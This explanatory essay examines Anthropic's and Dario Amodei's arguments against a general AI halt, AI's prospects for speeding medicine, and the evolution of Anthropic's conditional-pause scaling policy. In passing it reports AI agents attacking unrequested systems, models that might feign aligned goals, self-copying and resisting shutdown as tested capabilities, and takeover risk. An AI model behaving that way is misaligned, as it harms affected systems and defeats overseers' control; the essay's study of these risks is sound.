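# Dario Amodei and Anthropic on slowing AI while speeding up medicine

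## Why do Amodei and Anthropic oppose a general halt to AI development?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He began his career as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected his own family. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up that work, but quickly realised that it would also bring serious dangers. In 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI systems and studies how such systems might go wrong.

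Anthropic's leaders expect AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years. They also think it could cause a catastrophe, but from 2023 to the present they have refused to back a general halt to its development. The measures they would accept short of a halt have changed a good deal, most of all during 2026.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Narrow AI* does one kind of task, such as predicting the structures of proteins. *Powerful AI* is Amodei's term for AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in very many copies at once. Amodei (2026) sums it up in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

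A *general halt* would stop all frontier development, for a fixed or indefinite time, regardless of the models' test results. In a March 2023 open letter, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked for a general halt of at least six months to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A *conditional pause* begins when a model reaches a stated capability and ends when stated safeguards are in place. *Pacing*, a term Amodei has used since September 2026, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not using a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

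### The record since 2023

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's first long statement on the subject, came out two weeks before the open letter. In it, the company said it "might prefer" progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It also described several scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. In the worst, safety is unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. In a "near-pessimistic" one, the company said, its job could be to push for safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic therefore never ruled out a halt altogether, but it did not think it had the evidence to justify one.

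Amodei was blunter on the Logan Bartlett podcast on 6 October 2023, when he explained Anthropic's new responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it needs for which capabilities before it goes further. He placed the policy between two extremes. One was to build and release everything as fast as possible, and the other was to stop, either indefinitely or for a set period. He said he had some sympathy with the fear behind stopping, but "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

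The policy did include a provision for a pause, which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly defended that same month. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2023), told the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

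Amodei rejected a halt most firmly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wanted limited rules for the time being. He saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would become necessary, but said it would require better evidence of concrete, imminent danger than anyone then had.

By June Amodei wanted considerably more from government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests of risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The same month, Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t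 convinced* dates the post to 4 June. The post also said that the company expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that it could verify. A month later Amodei and several co-founders signed an open letter from employees of AI companies asking for the means to control the pace of frontier AI development. The company endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

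In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, had begun across the industry. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

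Amodei still opposed a halt, writing on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He promised in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### What to do with the time

One of Amodei's reasons against a halt concerned the AI of 2023, and he no longer thinks it applies. In September 2026, he wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compared working on their alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

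This is hindsight, but Anthropic's documents from the time support it. In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that many of its worst concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which an AI system helps supervise its own training using written principles. On that view, a halt in 2023 would have stopped safety research too.

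The argument overlooks the uses of a pause outside the laboratory. Governments and companies could have spent the time developing ways to check whether a rival has stopped training, which Anthropic now says are missing. Anthropic points out that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build and adds, "We don't have that long," so three more years would have helped. Amodei's partial answer, in a June 2026 essay, is that the radical effects of AI were not yet visible in those earlier years, which made it hard to persuade policymakers and hard to design the right policies even where the will existed.

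Amodei has reversed the argument for today's models. He wrote in September that current systems are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI go well or badly, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason to slow down, and it even lends some support to a full stop, since researchers could go on studying the models they already have. A defender of Anthropic could reply, as the company argued in 2023, that safety methods change as models grow, so work on current models will not settle what happens with later ones. That reply has force against a halt of many years, but much less against one of six months.

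### Lost benefits

The argument from AI's benefits is personal for Amodei. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits", Amodei wrote in the same essay where he asked for a slowdown. Kaplan had listed cancer treatments first among AI's benefits when he wrote to the Senate.

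AI's potential medical benefits are a serious argument against an indefinite halt, because people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The argument is weaker against a short halt, which would only delay those benefits. It also counts against pacing, since any slowdown that delays powerful AI delays whatever medicine it would bring. Amodei accepts a delay of a year or two despite this. The potential benefits are a reason to count each month of delay as a harm, but they don't show where the line between pacing and a halt should fall. The size of that harm depends on how much of medical progress needs frontier models.

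### China and enforcement

The main objection is that other countries would continue. In January 2026, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computing power, so suppressing it in one place would not suppress it everywhere. Even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, by mutual agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

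Amodei had held the core of this view for at least a year. In an interview published on 5 February 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), he discussed the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He called it "absolutely correct", according to the transcript at ChinaTalk, Schneider's podcast and newsletter. Anthropic has argued along similar lines elsewhere. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. In a paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and currently hold a substantial lead in computing power.

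Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he is less convinced than Anthropic that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, a claim he finds "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slight advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

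Amodei's January argument applied to slowing as much as to stopping. Taken literally, it would also rule out his September plan, in which companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of AI progress. The plan avoids this objection only because he now treats part of the American lead as something the United States can give up. In the 2025 interview, he had already suggested using six months of a hypothetical two-year lead to make AI safer, though he conceded that the idea might prove futile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the same reasoning in the November text and agrees with it, arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On this reading, competition with China limits how long the democracies can slow down alone but does not make slowing untenable.

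Enforcement is the harder problem, and Anthropic's June 2026 account of it is more useful than Amodei's flat statement in January. Anthropic argues that a pause would not mean much unless several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each confirmed that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data they use have many ordinary uses, and a developer that cheats could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change who is in front.

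No such mechanism exists yet, but Anthropic itself cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can build one. Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) criticized Amodei's January essay for not even discussing how to build the capacity to slow down. Anthropic has since promised research on that capacity. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, which he called the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. He also asked democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Evaluators inside American companies cannot see what a Chinese laboratory is doing, so the verification gap remains where it matters most. But Amodei, who earlier cited that gap as a reason not to try, is now asking governments to start closing it.

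### The AI Futures Project's alternative

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to the November essay within a day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes the sentence about a pause being infeasible and undesirable and argues for nearly the opposite. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. They would then proceed as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down as well.

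The fallback addresses much of the argument about authoritarian states. In January, Amodei assumed that a halt in the democracies would stay in force while China overtook them, but Lifland's would not. It would use up some of the American lead during the talks, which is a real drawback, though of the same kind as the six months Amodei was willing to give up. Lifland's argument is weaker on enforcement. A pause might signal good faith, but it would not let either government inspect the other's data centres, and a treaty without inspections would not resolve Anthropic's worry about secret training runs.

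The two sides disagree most about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Amodei thinks that a year or two, used well, could make a great difference. If he is right about the time needed, a domestic slowdown could fit within the American lead over China, and a halt would add little. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. If they are right, the democracies will run out of time to slow down on their own before the work is done. Neither man can show that his estimate is correct, and a plan that depends on the shorter one has less room for error.

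That makes the promise to stop more important, but the promise is vague, and Amodei attached no test to it. In 2023 Anthropic warned that the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases could look like the best ones until very powerful AI existed. It concluded that it should act as if it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Under the November 2026 promise, by contrast, Anthropic continues unless it becomes convinced that safe AI is out of reach. The company's own reasoning in June also implies that stopping alone would do little except put someone else in the lead.

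Anthropic's commercial position makes outsiders even more wary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and was then preparing to sell shares to the public on talk of a $30 trillion market. This stake is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide when the condition for stopping has been met, though it does not make the arguments about China or medicine wrong. Amodei's own proposals go some way towards giving others that decision, since he now wants the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release.

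## How could AI compress decades of medical progress, and does that require frontier models?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He counted those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that another year or two of AI progress at the established rate would probably produce powerful AI.

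Amodei's list of likely results includes treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list and expects many details to be wrong. He took more care over what limits progress in biology.

### From intelligence to discoveries

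Amodei asks what else a field needs before smarter researchers can speed it up, since an air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five factors: the speed of the physical world, the supply of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Biology is limited mainly by the first three. Cell cultures can take weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years. Biologists have a great deal of data, but much of it is noisy, and human metabolism is so complex that they struggle to isolate the effect of any one part.

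Many biologists have doubted that AI will help them much. As Amodei sums up their objection, AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that he has a different kind of AI in mind, a "virtual biologist" that would choose the experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways of measuring things. Such a system could work directly on the shortage of good data, though it would not make cells grow faster.

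Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Because most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

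Progress at ten times the usual rate would fit 50 to 100 years of advances into 5 to 10 years. Amodei does not expect a hundred times the rate because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers must repeat some experiments to learn what can't be deduced. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, but open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. Both would require at least a hundred times the present rate, but only the longer period leaves room for a long chain of experiments.

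Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and his evidence for it is thin. The 25-year wait for CRISPR looks like a missed chance only in hindsight, because nobody in the 1980s could tell which oddity of bacterial genetics would matter. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also do so partly because they have good laboratories and steady funding.

The forecast also requires the rest of biology to speed up. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and came ten times as fast, while everything else continued at its current pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years would bring roughly 28 to 55 years' worth. Amodei expects most other progress to follow from the major discoveries, but much of it consists of turning techniques into treatments, which requires clinical trials.

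### Waiting for trials

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Amodei says a candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Suppose discovery takes 7 of the 15 years, and testing and approval take the other 8. If AI made discovery ten times faster and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 8.7 years, and even instant discovery would leave 8.

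The number of drugs could grow much more than that. If laboratories sent ten times as many candidates into trials, and hospitals and regulators could handle them all, ten times as many drugs might come out. But patients would still wait 8.7 years for the first of them, which is most of Amodei's decade.

Failed trials lengthen the wait because researchers have to try again. Amodei allows for "a few tries". The table below is based on three consecutive tries, each starting from scratch.

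| Illustration (years) | Discovery | Testing and approval | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 7 | 8 | 15 | 45 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 | 26.1 |
| Discovery ten times faster, approval in one year | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

Real developers drop many drugs early and reuse what they have learned, so the last column overstates the wait. Even so, only the bottom row fits comfortably within the forecast of 5 to 10 years. The argument depends more on Amodei's own figure of one year for testing and approval than on the tenfold speed-up in discovery.

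Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it helps. Statistics support his argument, since a drug with twice the effect needs a trial only about a quarter the size, other things being equal. Regulators also have faster routes for drugs that work very well. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks it should have taken about two.

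However, the vaccines are a favourable case, because many volunteers in a pandemic trial are exposed to the virus within months, which gives results quickly. A strong drug for a slow disease can be tested on fewer patients, but researchers still have to follow them until the disease would have progressed. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, which takes decades. He hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will predict human results well enough to reduce the number of rounds of trials.

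In June 2026 Amodei turned that hope into proposals for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts elsewhere. He argues that these agencies built their procedures on the assumption that new drugs often fail and often cause harm, and that a surge of AI-designed candidates would overwhelm them. He wants the agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of slow experiments, so that they can adopt these methods as soon as they work. Predictions of toxicity might replace tests on several animal species. Better dose predictions could remove the need to test a wide range of doses in a trial, and comparison groups built from existing data could reduce the number of patients to recruit. He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval, and common approval rules across democratic countries.

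Of the proposals, using surrogate endpoints could save the most time. These are early measurements that stand in for a slower outcome, such as a blood marker used instead of tracking memory loss for years. They are also risky, because a drug can improve the marker without helping the patient. Researchers generally need some of the long studies a marker is meant to replace in order to find out whether it can be trusted. The first drugs for ageing or dementia may therefore progress at close to today's speed, even if later ones go faster.

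Amodei also calls for stricter rules on AI itself. He argues that frontier models bring new dangers that emerge quickly, whereas medicines already face regulators who expect the worst. For medical uses of AI, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss a serious risk. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less clear when an AI prediction replaces a safety test, because patients' safety then depends on the prediction being right.

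### AI-designed drugs so far

Drug developers who use AI have been more cautious about what faster discovery can achieve alone. *AI Meets IPF* (2025), by the team behind the lung drug rentosertib, says that advances in AI drug discovery do not matter unless trials show the drugs are safe and effective, and that no AI-discovered drug had yet made it through clinical testing. As of October 2026, none had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

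Rentosertib is a useful test because AI helped at both main stages of its discovery. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that no current therapy reverses. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify a target protein, TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The company went from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. This stage was therefore two to three times as fast as usual, a real gain but well short of a tenfold one.

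Insilico first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to check safety. In the groups taking the drug, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

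The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 patients on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The *TechBio 3.0* review notes that the treated group's gain exceeds the roughly 80 ml considered clinically meaningful. The difference between the groups was about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a margin of error that just includes zero. The result justifies a larger trial but does not yet establish that the drug works.

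The first patient in that larger trial received a dose in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that the main results should arrive in October 2029. The trial will take about twice as long as the AI-assisted search that produced the drug.

The evidence is much stronger for zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. In two phase 3 trials, the large studies usually run before seeking approval, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. One trial had 1,108 participants, and the drug also beat apremilast, an existing treatment, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. It later beat a rival pill in a direct comparison, according to BioWorld's *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*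 (2026). The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) reported serious adverse events at a rate of 3%, against less than 1% on placebo. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

It is less clear how much AI contributed to this success. Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and it was aiming at a target that biologists already knew. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and its head of research and development, Peter Tummino, rejects the label of first approved AI drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

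Zasocitinib also fits poorly with Amodei's argument about trials. The drug has a large effect that appeared in patients within 16 weeks, yet the FDA's decision will come about seven years after the compound was identified. Neither a weak drug nor a slow disease explains that wait. Some of it probably comes from running several trial phases in sequence, which reform might shorten, but the drug's strength alone did not reduce the wait to a year.

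Other candidates are still in trials or have failed. The American company Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise an asthma antibody, which it is testing in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Results are due around the end of 2028. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI-developed drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in later phases.

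Most drugs that enter trials fail in the later phases. About 70% pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose, according to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites. About 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs get through all three. Many fail because they do not work well enough, and a better-designed molecule doesn't help if it attacks the wrong target. If AI led to a better understanding of diseases, it could save far more time by preventing these failures than by designing molecules faster. So far there is little clinical evidence that AI can prevent these failures.

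### Would narrow AI be enough?

Specialised tools contributed to all of these drugs, and Amodei's favourite examples are specialised too. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won its creators a Nobel Prize. He cites it and its relative AlphaProteo as a proof of principle, while conceding that this comes from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Biologists use AlphaFold to answer questions they have already chosen. The tenfold speed-up depends on AI doing work that AlphaFold does not do, such as deciding which disease mechanism to study or inventing a new kind of microscope.

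Amodei also expects general AI to design better versions of AlphaFold, so he does not see general and narrow AI as rivals. That is plausible, but it means that the successes of narrow tools cannot show how much medicine would lose without general ones. The trials above cannot show this either, since none of them compares a general model running a research programme with specialists using narrow tools. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote, "We don't know exactly how AI will accelerate biomedical innovation".

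Several proposals for a halt try to keep narrow medical AI. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A technical body could grant exemptions for medical technology, even above the upper limit, subject to a veto by the United States or China. People could keep using existing AI models.

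Other proposals would restrict AI by type. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow narrow systems to work on problems in biology and medicine during a long moratorium, and would permit more uses as understanding improves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to prevent AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. Amodei's virtual biologist fits that description almost exactly, whereas AlphaFold falls outside it.

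These exemptions would allow less in practice than they appear to. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, any training run above the lower limit could use only methods on an approved list, so a medical model that needed a new method would have to wait for permission. The treaty would also ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, so a laboratory would need an exemption to retrain a general model extensively for biology.

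The timing of a halt also matters, because a later one could leave medicine with more capable models but less freedom to use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes letting people keep running existing AI systems during a halt, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers built catastrophically dangerous systems before the halt began, however, regulators would have to monitor how people used them, perhaps by looking for work on biological weapons, and this monitoring would also cover legitimate biologists.

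Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI capabilities. In medicine, the main loss would be the virtual biologist, since researchers could keep many of the specialised tools and governments could reform drug approval during a halt. That loss would be very large if Amodei is right about the tenfold speed-up. But if slow trials and poor knowledge of disease continue to hold drugs back, much of the benefit would not reach patients within the decade he forecasts, even without the treaty.

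## How was a conditional pause meant to work, and what became of it?

The draft treaty would stop training at a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of how models performed on tests. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* for stopping only when a model's capabilities became dangerous. He disclosed at the top of the post that he had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). The post does not mention medicine, but a pause that starts late and ends when a known condition is met would probably harm patients less than an open-ended one.

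### Hubinger's plan

The plan needs two kinds of test. A *capability evaluation* measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers without human help. A *safety evaluation* measures when, if ever, the model would try something, such as talking people out of shutting it down.

Hubinger thought developers could already run reliable capability evaluations, given careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Nobody yet knew how to run reliable safety evaluations. A model might only pretend to share its makers' goals, so he wanted tests based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network.

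In Hubinger's account, companies first promise to stop scaling up when a model reaches stated capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated safety and security targets. While models are weak, capability evaluations are almost all that is needed, because they show that a model could not take over even if it tried. Governments then turn the companies' promises into law. By the time a model might be able to take over, researchers know what evidence would show that they understand it well enough, and governments require that evidence. A developer that cannot supply it cannot resume scaling, which gives it a strong reason to move money and staff from scaling to interpretability. Hubinger offered this as one way for things to go well, not as a forecast.

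He welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked a workable demand. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of when it should end, and could ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. He also thought a rule tied to dangerous capabilities makes clear what harm it is meant to prevent, while a pause without such a trigger has no visible link to risk.

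He also argued that an immediate pause would take away value that companies and governments already have, while a conditional one would take away only what they might gain from future models. People give up possible gains more readily, so he expected them to agree to strict rules early. He sympathised with those who wanted a full stop, but did not think it was realistic yet.

The point about cost helps explain why a company would make such a promise in 2023, but it also suggests that the promise would weaken as a model neared the threshold. The model's future value would then become present value, and the company would have to make the sacrifice that Hubinger thought it would resist. His plan therefore depended on governments acting before that happened.

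### The objections

Some critics doubted that any set of tests would be enough, because a model could pass every test people had thought of and still be dangerous in a way nobody had considered. They wanted developers to stop until they could estimate that remaining risk. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and proposed tests of understanding, which would require a developer to know its model well enough to notice what the other tests had missed. Critics also pointed out that testers must find everything a clever user might later get the model to do with better tools. Hubinger thought capability evaluations could overcome such difficulties with enough work.

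The tests of understanding did not exist, and Hubinger wanted every RSP to leave an explicit gap for them. One critic feared that companies would eventually fill the gap with whatever standard they could meet, and asked for strict definitions immediately. Hubinger replied that any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game. In the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant doubted that even later benchmarks could withstand the pressure of billions or trillions of dollars. Both participants agreed that "Conditional Pause Commitments" would be a better name for such policies, and described the missing parts of Anthropic's policy as an IOU.

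That gap weakens Hubinger's complaint that pause campaigners didn't say what would end a pause, because his own plan didn't say this for the most dangerous models either. One reader suggested resuming when scientists know much better how to build AI that does not threaten extinction, but added that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. Both sides needed the same missing test, but they disagreed about what developers should do in the meantime. Letting them continue is safe only if capability evaluations detect the danger in time.

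The most damaging objection was that companies would not stop voluntarily. In early 2025, a reader looking back on the post wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reader thought that RSPs backed by regulation, perhaps international, might still be "pauses done right", but no longer saw a likely path to good policies at 80% of companies, or to lasting American rules, before very capable AI arrived. Hubinger replied that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as he could, since government action was the second step of his plan. The post supports his reply, though its title suggests that company policies are enough.

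### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy a month before Hubinger's post. The policy set out AI safety levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards loosely modelled on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model at the time, needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

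Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it also welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more hardware. The company designed the tests to trigger early, when effective computing power would still have to grow about sixfold to reach the real danger point. If a model triggered a test, training would continue under the next level's safeguards if they were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume after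 showing that the test had been too sensitive and writing a better one, or after putting the safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to plan its finances for a pause and to keep its existing models available to partners during it. A medical researcher would have had to wait for the next model but could have kept using the current one.

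Anthropic wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. It allowed for much looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

### From a stop to added safeguards

Anthropic changed its position on competitors in October 2024. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate. It still had to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, but it expected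 temporary measures to make the harshest steps rare.

Anthropic also found testing harder than it had hoped. In its log of policy updates, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. The new version of the policy dropped the figure. In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the ASL-4 tests before it built models that needed ASL-3, though it described several more dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger protection. These changes undermine the part of Hubinger's plan that had looked most secure, its reliance on capability evaluations to show when to stop.

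If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, its rule was to treat the model as having crossed it. This mattered in May 2025, when the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards but could not rule it out. It added the safeguards as a precaution and released the model instead of pausing.

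The policy worked well here. Anthropic had expected that a model might soon need ASL-3, and the possibility of having to stop gave it a reason to prepare in advance. Because it was ready, it did not have to stop. But Anthropic knew how to build protections against misuse, which was not true of the tests of understanding that Hubinger wanted for models capable of taking over.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by a few employees would add little to the risks in question. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place but complains that the requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

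### The cost to biologists

Anthropic's safeguards affect medical research most directly through *classifiers*, separate AI models that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden requests, clearly harmless ones, and ones that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker. Biologists probably make many requests of the last kind, because knowing how a virus spreads can help in making a vaccine or a weapon.

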